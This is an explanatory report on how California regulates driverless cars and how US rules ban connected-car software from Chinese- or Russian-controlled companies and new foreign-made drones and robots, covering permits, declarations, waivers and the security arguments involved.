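Emergency crews need to reach someone who can move a stopped car, often before there is time to consider blame. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

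Since 1 July, companies running driverless cars have had to staff an emergency telephone line whenever their cars are on public roads. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Each car also needs a two-way voice link, so that an official beside it can reach remote staff within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

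The other new tool is emergency geofencing, an electronic message that marks an area as closed to driverless cars. When a local emergency official sends one, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to get out. The company can lose its permit if its cars break the restriction, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

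In July 2026, ABC7 San Francisco reported that a San Francisco supervisor, a member of the city's legislature, was seeking fines for driverless cars that interfere with emergency operations (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*).

### What the DMV can do to a permit

Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, so it was hard to respond to serious problems that didn't justify shutting a company down. When cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

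The DMV can now itself reduce a company's fleet, limit the areas, road types, weather or hours in which it operates, or require a person in each car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company may request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing. To have a restriction lifted, the company must satisfy the DMV that it has addressed the problem.

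A company can lose its permit over what it tells the regulator as well as over how its cars drive. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV acted against Cruise after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. The car and the company were easy to identify, but the dispute was about what the car had done, and Cruise held the best evidence of that.

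### Is a notice without a fine too weak?

The notice has less direct effect than an ordinary ticket. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. The committee's briefing says that a notice has no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do on receiving one. No set number of notices triggers action. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice.

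Supporters see the notice mainly as a source of data. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, argued that with enough notices the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits. This makes sense for a fleet whose cars share software, because one illegal U-turn may reveal a fault that needs correcting in hundreds of cars.

Phil Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rodriguez that even a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He thought that what happened after a citation mattered more than whether it carried a fine.

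San Francisco's parking tickets, which do carry fines, support him to some extent. Waymo received 589 in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million, or a little over $50,000 a month. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. Because its service was growing quickly, the figures can't show how many tickets it would have received without fines, but they do show that it could afford to pay them.

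Losing a permit is a much greater threat than a fine, but only if companies expect the DMV to use its power. Before the new rules, the DMV had acted against just two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. Unlike a permit sanction, a fine also lets a regulator punish a minor offence without taking cars off the road. California could have adopted both penalties.

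### Since July

The DMV does not appear to have published a count of notices, so it is unclear how many officers have issued, which companies received them, or what followed. The clearest evidence of how the department uses its new powers is a restriction it placed on Waymo.

In June Waymo recalled its software because it could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The company restricted its freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to the NHTSA recall record. But three of its cars later drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On 10 November another tried to get round California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and a video of it spread on social media.

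The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting the next day, citing an imminent hazard and "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had involved no collisions or injuries. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere in the United States, although California's order didn't apply there. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

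The ban is good evidence that permits matter more than tickets. No plausible traffic fine would have led Waymo to stop using freeways in three other states as well, and the DMV acted within a day of the second incident. The ban is weaker evidence that the notices are useful. The DMV reportedly acted because of the incidents, and it can question a company about any credible report, including one on social media. Notices may be more useful for ordinary violations that nobody films.

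### When private individuals own the cars

Driverless cars are easy to trace to a company in California partly because so few companies operate them. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a human driver and six to test without one, while only one or two held the deployment permit that allows operation outside a test programme. Their cars belong to marked fleets, and the company that owns a car usually also maintains it, supervises it and developed its software. That company could lose its permit, so it has good reason to answer the DMV's letters.

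Private ownership would separate these roles. The regulations call someone who owns or leases a driverless car but did not make its driving system an "end user". An officer would still issue the notice to the manufacturer, but leaving it with the registration papers would mean leaving it in the end user's car. The rule on notices doesn't require the end user to pass it on, and the manufacturer's 72 hours begin only when it receives the notice, so sending it directly to the manufacturer would be more reliable.

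It would also be harder to tell who was driving a privately owned car. An empty driver's seat shows that a robotaxi is driving itself, but a private owner may be sitting behind the wheel with the system on or off. California now allows, but does not require, turquoise exterior lamps that light up when the system is engaged. The mandatory recorder keeps the 30 seconds before a collision, so it would not help if a car ran a red light and hit nothing. The DMV would then need the manufacturer's data, and the manufacturer would have an interest in showing that the owner was driving.

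The regulations already keep some responsibility with the manufacturer after a sale. The manufacturer must not let a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the available safety updates. If the DMV suspends the permit, the manufacturer must stop the affected cars from driving themselves and notify their owners. A suspension would affect thousands of people who had paid for the feature and done nothing wrong, which might make the DMV more reluctant to order one.

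### Texas and the United Kingdom

A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, even when the owner is not in the car, so police can issue an ordinary ticket. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) gives figures for one city, though parking tickets never depended on finding a driver. The Texas rule works well for a robotaxi company but is less clear for a private car, whose buyer might own the driving system or only have a licence to use it.

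The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with private cars more directly. Before the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself, a company, such as the carmaker or software developer, must accept responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. If the car needs someone who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but still has duties such as insuring it. A car that travels without such a person needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

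British regulators will be able to fine the responsible company as well as suspend or withdraw its authorisation, which gives them an option between recording an offence and imposing a ban. An officer will still need to know whether the car was driving itself at the time, and the Act provides for companies to share data that could show this. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

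## The American rule on the origin of connected-car software

American carmakers and importers now have to find out who wrote the software in their new cars, which a VIN doesn't show. Starting with 2027 models, the US Commerce Department bars new cars whose communications or self-driving software comes from a company under Chinese or Russian control. Sellers of cars with other foreign software of this kind must certify that it doesn't come from such a company.

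The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has kept it. According to BIS's *Connected Vehicles*, the rule is needed because Chinese and Russian law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence services, so either government could force a carmaker or supplier to hand over sensitive data or open American cars to remote access.

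### Which cars and which software

The rule is Subpart D of Part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025). It covers new road vehicles that communicate wirelessly, including nearly every new car today. It leaves out vehicles rated at more than 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) when fully loaded, so it does not stop a driverless heavy lorry from running on Chinese software. Robots fall under a separate FCC listing.

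The rule covers two systems in the car. A vehicle connectivity system is hardware or software that directly enables the car to send, receive or process radio signals above 450 megahertz, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The definition excludes parts that only sense the surroundings, such as radar and lidar, and parts that only receive signals, such as satellite navigation. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can do all the driving for a sustained period, even if only on certain roads. This definition excludes driver assistance that needs a person to keep watching the road.

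"Covered software" is the application, middleware and system software that runs on the main processors of either system, if anyone outside the United States has an interest in it. (Middleware connects applications to the operating system.) The definition excludes firmware, most open-source software and components that predate 17 March 2026.

A supplier counts as Chinese or Russian if it meets any one of these tests:

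- It acts on the orders of either government, or of a body that either government directs or mostly finances.
- It is a citizen or resident of either country, and not a US citizen or permanent resident.
- It is a company with its headquarters, main place of business or incorporation there.
- It is a company anywhere in the world that such people or bodies have the power to control, even if they have never used that power.

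The last test has no fixed percentage. Control can come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority", board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. A German company doesn't count as Chinese just because it employs Chinese citizens, but its Shanghai subsidiary does if it is incorporated there.

The rule bars the import or sale of cars with covered software from China or Russia and, from a later date, the import of connectivity hardware from either country. A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control can't sell connected cars in the United States even if American companies supplied all the software and hardware, and it can't run a commercial service there with self-driving cars. The prohibitions apply to companies that act knowingly, which includes those that deliberately avoid finding out.

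### The timetable

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | The rule takes effect |
| 17 March 2026 | Cut-off for older software components |
| Model year 2027 | Ban on covered software, and on sales by carmakers under Chinese or Russian control |
| 1 January 2029 | Ban on connectivity hardware that has no model year |
| Model year 2030 | Ban on all other connectivity hardware |

A software component that a Chinese company wrote before the March 2026 cutoff may stay in new cars indefinitely, provided no Chinese or Russian entity maintains or alters it afterwards, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). The component loses this exemption if its original author fixes a security flaw. A carmaker that wants to keep it must therefore find someone else to maintain the code or leave the flaw unfixed.

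### Firmware, open source and downloadable driving models

The rule excludes firmware, which is software written for a particular device, mainly to control it, such as the code inside a modem. A Chinese modem can therefore keep its Chinese firmware until the hardware ban applies to the modem. That ban covers only connectivity hardware, so a Chinese lidar sensor and its firmware appear to be allowed even after 2030.

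The open-source exclusion is harder to apply. Software qualifies if all of its human-readable source code is available for anyone to use, study, change and redistribute, unless someone has modified the software "for proprietary purposes" and not shared the modified version.

Suppose an American carmaker downloads a driving model from a Chinese developer and trains it further on recordings from its own cars. The download consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. Weights aren't human-readable source code, and developers often publish them without the training code or data. On a strict reading, a release of weights alone is not open source, so the model is ordinary Chinese software. The rule doesn't mention weights, and BIS might take a looser view. The table shows the likely result under each reading for a model released after the March 2026 cut-off.

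| What the carmaker does | If weights count as source code | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model unchanged | Allowed | Barred |
| Adapts it and publishes the result | Allowed | Barred |
| Adapts it and keeps the result private | Probably barred | Barred |

A carmaker would normally want to keep its adapted model private, because the extra training gives it an advantage over competitors. If weights count as source code, the rule would then allow the untouched Chinese model but bar the version that an American company had retrained and tested, which is the opposite of what the security argument would imply.

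One reading of the rule avoids this problem. Carmakers must keep records of who wrote "all proprietary additions" to the software, which suggests that BIS may care mainly about who made those changes. If so, an American company's changes to an open model would pass. The text doesn't settle the question, but a carmaker can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which the bureau aims to give within 60 days and may publish with confidential details removed.

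The model's release date may matter more than its licence. If the Chinese developer released it before 17 March 2026, it probably qualifies for the exemption for older components. The carmaker can then alter the model without losing the exemption, because only Chinese or Russian alterations end it. Installing the developer's next version would end the exemption.

### The declaration of conformity

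A company whose software or hardware has a foreign origin that is not prohibited must file a declaration of conformity with BIS. For software, the filer is the American company that makes the car, imports it or adds the self-driving software. Importers of connectivity hardware file their own. A car needs no declaration if the only foreign interest is a shareholding that gives no control.

The company must file a declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. One declaration can cover all the cars that use the same software, grouped by make, model and VIN series (the range of identification numbers given to those cars). If nothing relevant has changed a year later, the company can file a short confirmation instead.

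The declaration names the company and a contact person and lists the cars. An authorised representative certifies that the software is not Chinese or Russian and that the company has checked its supply chain. The company must hold records, such as a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components and where each came from). The records must show at least the author, timestamp, component name and supplier of each proprietary addition. The company must also take "all possible measures" to ensure that suppliers produce their own documents if BIS asks. It must keep its business records of the transactions for ten years, but doesn't have to send BIS the bill of materials.

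For example, suppose an American importer plans to bring in the first 2028 models of a German electric car on 1 September 2027. It has to file by 3 July. The importer checks three pieces of software:

1. A South Korean company wrote the program that connects the car to the mobile network. This is covered software and it is foreign, but it is permitted.
2. A Chinese company wrote the program for the satellite navigation receiver. The receiver can't transmit, so the program is outside the rule.
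3. A German supplier provides the system that drives the car on motorways. Its Shanghai subsidiary rewrote the lane-changing component early in 2027, so the importer can't bring in the car.

A declaration can't fix the third problem, so either the supplier must replace the component with one written elsewhere, or the importer must ask BIS for permission and wait for an answer. The component could have stayed if the subsidiary had finished it in 2025 and not changed it since.

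Suppose the supplier replaces it and the importer files on time, but in February 2028 the importer learns that the Shanghai office also wrote part of the braking software in 2027. The importer then has 30 days to stop importing and selling the car, and 60 days to correct its declaration.

If one of these cars crashed while driving itself, BIS could match its VIN to the declaration and demand the records, which should name the company behind each component. An injured person couldn't do this, because BIS doesn't publish declarations. The records also might not show which software version the car was running, because an update alone doesn't require a new declaration. The prohibitions apply to the import and sale of new cars, so it is unclear how far they cover an update that a car downloads years later.

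### Permission to do what the rule forbids

One of the two ways BIS can lift the prohibitions is through a general authorization, a standing permission that any eligible company can use without applying. Companies under Chinese or Russian control are not eligible. The first general authorization covers limited uses such as display, testing and racing. BIS narrowed it on 18 June 2026, restricting short-term imports to testing and making clear that it doesn't cover personal use, according to Hogan Lovells' *US OICTS creates approved supplier list for connected vehicle supply chains*. The second general authorization covers cars and parts that enter the country only for re-export.

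BIS's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026), issued the same day, lets suppliers apply to join an Approved Supplier Registry. Once BIS lists a supplier and its product, any eligible carmaker can use that product without submitting its own application. Applicants agree to let BIS publish their name and a description of the product, so the registry could become the only official public list connecting particular suppliers to this software. The registry has not yet appeared on BIS's *General Authorizations* page, where the bureau promises to publish it.

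Other companies need a specific authorization. Applicants must disclose who ultimately owns the companies involved, describe the software or hardware, and propose ways to keep the Chinese or Russian government from influencing it. BIS aims to decide within 90 days. It can attach conditions, and it can withdraw the authorization at any time. It doesn't publish its decisions.

Two decisions in 2026 became public because the companies, both Swedish carmakers controlled by the Chinese group Geely, announced them. Volvo Cars received an authorization in May after discussions with American officials about its governance, technology and data security. In June BIS refused one to Polestar, even though Volvo builds the Polestar 3 in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). Polestar can sell its remaining stock and service existing cars, but not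 sell new vehicles from model year 2027.

The two companies may have offered different safeguards, so the different outcomes don't prove that BIS was inconsistent. Outsiders can't tell, and neither can Polestar, according to Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026). An appeal might have clarified the matter, because BIS has to give written reasons when it decides one. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *US bans Polestar from selling vehicles amid tightening of China-linked connected-vehicle rules* reported that Polestar chose not to appeal.

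Ford says American developers wrote the software in its Lincoln Nautilus, but a factory in China installs it. Ford told Reuters that it therefore needed government approval and that it expected to start importing 2027 models in January, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). On 1 December, Bea (2026), in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, still listed Ford among the companies that had requested authorization.

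### Who checks the declarations

Enforcement depends mainly on the filer's own supply-chain checks. BIS can verify a declaration, but it tells companies that it will follow up directly only if it needs more information. Companies can hire outside assessors, who can't be under Chinese or Russian control, but don't have to unless BIS makes it a condition of a specific authorization.

In *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a paperwork filing, BIS expects about 430 declarations, applications and requests for opinions a year, and allows an average of 20 staff hours for each. That comes to 8,600 hours a year, or the work of about four full-time employees. Twenty hours is enough to read a declaration and query something odd, but not to trace who wrote a self-driving system with thousands of components.

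Wilful violations of the rule can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Knowingly making a false statement to the government is a separate crime. BIS can also demand records under oath and issue subpoenas. These penalties and powers give large carmakers, which have a lot to lose, good reason to question their suppliers. They are less effective if a supplier lies convincingly, because the carmaker has then not acted knowingly and BIS may never look at the code.

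BIS does not appear to have announced any audit or penalty under the rule so far, which isn't surprising because the software ban first applies to 2027 models. The refusal of Polestar shows that BIS will keep a company out of the market when its ownership is plain, but not whether it can catch a hidden supplier.

### The security case and the industry's objections

A supplier that maintains a car's software can change it after sale, and a government might force it to do so. Inspecting the code and allowing any that is safe, whoever wrote it, would therefore offer BIS little protection against later changes. A test of ownership and control addresses that risk directly, but crudely. It bars harmless software from a Chinese company and does nothing about careless security at a supplier from anywhere else.

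The industry's main objection is that software often has no single origin. Before BIS finalised the rule, the parts suppliers' association Mema pointed out that global teams develop software together, and asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code". The final rule partly resolves this, because the citizenship of individual employees does not count. But it sets no minimum amount of Chinese code, so a small contribution from a Chinese subsidiary could still count. Records of who wrote each component are easiest to keep during development, but a carmaker may be asking about code that has already passed through several companies.

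BIS estimates that each company will spend 310 to 430 hours understanding the rule and making its first checks, at a cost of about $57,000 to $77,000, and then $24,200 to $48,400 a year. Those are small sums for a carmaker, but they cover only checks and paperwork. Replacing a supplier costs far more, and companies are already doing it. General Motors has given some suppliers until 2027 to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains. Pirelli, an Italian tyremaker with a large Chinese shareholder, said it would make one affected product in the United States, and the Italian government limited how many directors that shareholder could appoint. Hardware will probably be harder to replace than software, as researchers at the Rhodium Group have argued.

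A bill in Congress, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, would tighten the rule by covering more hardware and software, cutting back the exclusions, and ending existing general authorizations by 2032, according to the legal briefing *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3 Creating a Trusted Supplier Program*. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, reported that the bill's ownership thresholds could affect carmakers with headquarters outside China. A fixed threshold would be easier to apply than the present test of who has the power to control a company, but also easier to avoid, since a shareholder could sell just enough to fall below it.

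## The American ban on new foreign-made drones and robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio and telecommunications regulator, restricts imports of drones and walking robots, which the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars doesn't cover. It has refused to approve most new models of foreign-made drones since 22 December 2025 and of foreign-made mobile robots since 28 July 2026. Companies need the FCC's approval to import or sell most electronic devices in the United States, so these refusals work as import bans.

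### How a radio approval became an import ban

Almost every electronic device gives off radio waves, deliberately or as a by-product, and can interfere with other equipment. The FCC therefore requires an approval called an equipment authorization before anyone imports, markets or sells a model. Makers of some devices can use a simpler procedure in which they declare compliance themselves.

The Covered List added a security test to this technical approval. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC keeps this list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Nothing on it can receive a new authorization, even through the streamlined procedure. The first entries, in March 2021, named five Chinese companies, including the telecoms maker Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the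 Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes how the FCC then moved from listing companies to listing whole product categories. The FCC added drones first, then internet routers in March 2026, and then robots and power inverters on the same day in July.

National security agencies decide which products the FCC adds to the list, and in its notice on robots the FCC (2026) concluded that the law required it to follow their finding. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent that finding on 27 July, and the FCC listed robots the next day, leaving no time for public comment.

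### Drones

The drone entry covers complete drones and their "critical components", such as flight controllers, motors, cameras and batteries. The FCC interprets "critical components" as parts designed mainly for drones, so a general-purpose camera that can be attached to a drone can still get approval. The entry also implements part of a defence law that Congress passed in December 2024, which named communications and video equipment from DJI and another Chinese drone maker, Autel.

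According to the FCC (2025), the security agencies feared that hostile actors could use foreign-made drones for attacks, surveillance and data theft. They also thought that relying on imports weakened American drone makers. The FCC has since changed the entry several times:

| Date | What the FCC did |
|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Listed foreign-made drones and critical components |
| 7 January 2026 | Exempted, until 1 January 2027, drones and parts that the military has cleared or that meet the Buy American standard |
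| June 2026 | Exempted toy drones |
| 21 July 2026 | Extended the January exemptions to 1 January 2028 |

The Buy American standard is a federal test of where a product and its parts come from. Shepardson (2026) reported the toy exemption in *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*. Other makers can ask the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which takes a product off the list. These approvals were due to end on 31 December 2026, but the FCC said in August that they would continue as long as a company followed its plan for moving production to the United States and complied with the government's updated checks.

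Owners can keep flying any drone the FCC approved before the listing, and shops can keep selling approved models for now. On 17 July the FCC proposed to stop the import and marketing of approved drones, drone parts and video surveillance equipment from nine companies, including the agricultural drone maker XAG, according to sUAS News' *FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban* (2026). The proposal is still pending and would not stop people from flying drones they already own.

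DJI called the proposal a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*. In December the FCC had said its decision did not prevent retailers from importing and selling approved models. That statement applied only to the December decision, but a retailer who ordered stock because of it would have reason to complain.

### Six tests for a robot

The July listing covers "advanced robotic devices". Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a law firm's briefing, reproduces the definition. A machine counts only if it meets all six tests:

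1. It can move or navigate on the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
4. It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
5. It has a component that can connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more in either direction.
6. It runs on software that controls its navigation, movement, perception, data collection or remote command.

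The thresholds are low. Ordinary Wi-Fi is far faster than 200 kilobits per second, and a wired connection counts too. A robot meets the second test whether it works on its own or someone steers it from across a room. Because the weight includes the dock, a small robot vacuum can exceed 4.4 pounds. The FCC has confirmed that the listing covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the definition, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

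The software test expressly includes AI model weights, whether they run on the robot or elsewhere, so a maker can't avoid the definition by moving the robot's AI to a data centre.

Six kinds of machine are excluded:

- connected vehicles of any weight
- vehicles that run only on rails
- drones, which have their own entry
- underwater vehicles that can operate without a person aboard
- medical devices, such as surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs
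- fixed robots for industrial or medical use, such as the jointed arms on car production lines

The last exclusion exempts most factory robots. An arm bolted to the floor is exempt even though it may have cameras, a network connection and another company's AI model, and can injure someone. The same arm on a moving base falls under the ban, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban. This distinction is hard to justify by the risk of hacking, because an intruder could reach either arm over the network. The exclusion does save manufacturers a good deal of money.

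The Commerce Department's rule leaves out heavy driverless lorries, and the FCC's ban excludes them too because they are connected vehicles. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that Commerce intends to address commercial vehicles separately.

### What makes a robot foreign

A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which the government wrote for its own purchases. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65 per cent of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75 per cent for items delivered from 2029.

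Suppose a company assembles a humanoid robot in Texas from $20,000 of parts, including $13,400 of American parts. The domestic share is 67 per cent, so the robot passes the 65 per cent test and stays off the Covered List. It would fail the 75 per cent test in 2029, which would require more than $15,000 of American parts. If the total cost stayed the same, the company would have to replace more than $1,600 of foreign parts with American ones to pass.

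It is unclear how the 2029 change will affect a model that the FCC has already approved. The Buy American threshold depends on when a product is delivered, whereas the FCC approves a model once. If the FCC approved the Texas robot in 2028, the company could probably keep selling it, since approved models generally stay on the market. A new version that needed its own approval in 2029 would have to meet the higher threshold.

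Parts from allied countries don't count as domestic. In the example, the result would be the same whether the other $6,600 went to suppliers in Japan or China. Sidley notes that the Defense Department's purchasing rules do credit parts from treaty partners, so a company that uses the wrong rules could easily misjudge whether its robot qualifies.

The maker's nationality doesn't matter either. A Chinese-owned company could build a qualifying robot in Ohio, unless another entry on the list names that company. A robot that an American company assembles in Mexico is foreign-produced even if every part came from the United States.

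An applicant for FCC approval must certify that its product is not on the Covered List, so it does the cost calculation itself. The FCC can act against false certifications. Its January guidance on drones said applicants must be able to show where a product came from, but it did not require specific documents. For robots, Sidley advises companies to do the cost calculation and keep a record of it. A supplier could still lie to an honest applicant, as under the connected-car rule.

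### Where the software comes from

On Sidley's reading, the origin of a robot's software does not affect whether the ban applies. The definition mentions software and model weights only to determine whether a machine is an advanced robotic device. Whether that device is foreign-produced depends on where the maker built it and what its components cost. The table applies these criteria to four robots that have no conditional approval.

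| Robot | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Built in the United States with 67% domestic parts, running a Chinese AI model | No |
| The same robot with an American AI model | No |
| Built in Germany, running an American AI model | Yes |
| Built in the United States with 50% domestic parts, running an American AI model | Yes |

This fits poorly with the government's security argument. The agencies warned that someone could use foreign robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". Whoever writes and updates the software could do that more easily than whoever makes the motors. The Commerce Department's rule for cars covers software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, but neither that rule nor the ban covers a Chinese AI model in an American-built robot.

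The drone entry is less clear, because its critical components include "any associated software". A foreign flight-control program might therefore count as one, although the FCC approves devices, not programs. Drones that meet the Buy American standard are exempt until 2028 regardless.

A separate FCC rule does cover the components inside a device, but only the hardware. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has refused approval to certain products that contain "logic-bearing components" from companies named on the Covered List, wherever the product was assembled. Within days it barred two products because they contained parts from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. Wiley warns that the rule may be hard to comply with because no central list names the companies whose components trigger it.

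### Conditional approval

A company whose robot counts as foreign-produced can ask the Department of War to exempt the robot. Homeland Security can also approve drones, routers and inverters, but only the Department of War can exempt robots. The department must receive applications by 1 January 2028.

According to Steptoe, an applicant's disclosures must include its parents, its subsidiaries and anyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The applicant must also give the nationality and country of residence of its directors and executives, and report any foreign government ownership, financing or influence.

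The company must also submit a bill of materials and state the country of origin of every component, of the robot's design, and of its software and firmware. It must say who owns the intellectual property and who is responsible for software updates. The origin of the software is therefore a factor in the decision on an exemption, although it doesn't affect whether the ban applies.

Finally, the company needs a plan, with dates, for making the robot in the United States, including how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest. A company officer certifies the application, and the company then reports its progress every quarter. The department can end an approval and permanently bar the company from reapplying, and the department's decisions are final.

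The first publicly known conditional approvals for ground robots went to Husqvarna, a Swedish company that makes robotic lawn mowers, according to the review site Vacuum Wars. They show that a foreign maker can get through the process, but they are weak evidence of a Chinese maker's chances, since the department examines ownership and foreign government influence, among other things.

### Robots already on the market

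The listing applies to new models. Companies can keep importing and selling robots the FCC approved before 28 July 2026, and owners can keep using them. According to Sidley, a robot that had no approval by that date is barred even if it was already in a warehouse. The FCC's fact sheet says the listing doesn't affect federal agencies. An agency can therefore buy a new foreign robot that a shop can't sell to the public, if the agency's own purchasing rules allow it.

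Without a waiver, the listing would have stopped security fixes for robots people already owned. Under an FCC rule that took effect in December 2025, makers can't use the normal procedures to change approved equipment once it falls under the Covered List. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted that restriction for software and firmware on the day of the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, makers can send out updates that protect consumers, including updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep robots working with new operating systems.

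The waiver doesn't specify whether a maker may replace a robot's AI model with one that gives it new abilities. An update that keeps a robot working clearly qualifies, but one that lets a warehouse robot climb stairs might not.

Hardware changes need separate permission. In October 2026 Intel asked the FCC to exempt the automated vehicles that carry silicon wafers and supplies around its chip factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots*. The FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to prevent "potential disruptions" in chip manufacturing for Intel's customers, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). Wiley describes a waiver from the same week, apparently this one, as the first to allow hardware changes to a robot approved before the listing.

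Chinese makers face the greatest uncertainty. Chinese robotics companies worried about losing the American market for future products, Chen (2026) reported in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*. Unitree, which made the humanoid in the Macau incident, can keep selling any model the FCC approved in time. To sell a successor, it would need either a conditional approval or an American factory and mostly American parts.

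A company that designs and assembles its robots in the United States could still fail the 65 per cent test if it buys motors, batteries and sensors from Asia. Unlike the drone entry, the robot entry doesn't list parts separately, so the company can import a motor, but the motor's cost counts against the finished robot.

### The security case and the objections

The security agencies based their case partly on real incidents. In early 2026, a vulnerability allowed remote access to as many as 7,000 home robots, according to K&L Gates, and Sidley says it exposed camera feeds and maps of homes. A mobile robot with a networked camera is a more serious target than a fixed camera because an intruder could also move it.

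There is also a good argument for acting early, because blocking a new model is cheaper than removing thousands of robots from homes and factories later. The Foundation for American Innovation compares robots with foreign telecoms equipment, which became deeply embedded in communications networks before governments acted.

The incident is weaker evidence for a ban based on place of manufacture. American companies also ship insecure software, and a mandatory security test would deal with that problem wherever a robot was made. The ban also leaves older approved models on sale while blocking newer ones that may be more secure. As with connected cars, a security test couldn't guard against harmful updates released later. But that is a reason to check who controls the software, which the ban's "foreign-produced" criterion doesn't do.

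The ban is partly meant to support American industry. The agencies named dependence on foreign suppliers as a risk in itself, and more American factories would reduce that dependence. The Foundation for American Innovation sees the ban primarily as a security measure, but also welcomes the protected market it creates for American manufacturers. However, a company could win approval partly by making promises about hiring and floor space, which don't show whether a particular robot is safe from hackers.

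Critics also object to the ban's breadth. Tom's Hardware cited a Verge report that the FCC may have banned new foreign robot vacuums by accident. Sidley thinks the government meant to include consumer devices, because some of its evidence came from household robots. Either way, robot lawn mowers now face the same import test as humanoid robots. Morrison Foerster notes that the ban treats all foreign countries alike on paper but is widely understood to target China. It also affects manufacturers in Sweden, Germany and Japan, who must either apply to the American military or move production.

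The robot ban threatened to disrupt Intel, which makes chips in the United States, even though the government wants more chips made there. Intel had the lawyers and political importance to get a waiver within days of its request becoming public. A small warehouse that needs a modified robot may find a waiver much harder to get.

### What the ban can tell an investigator

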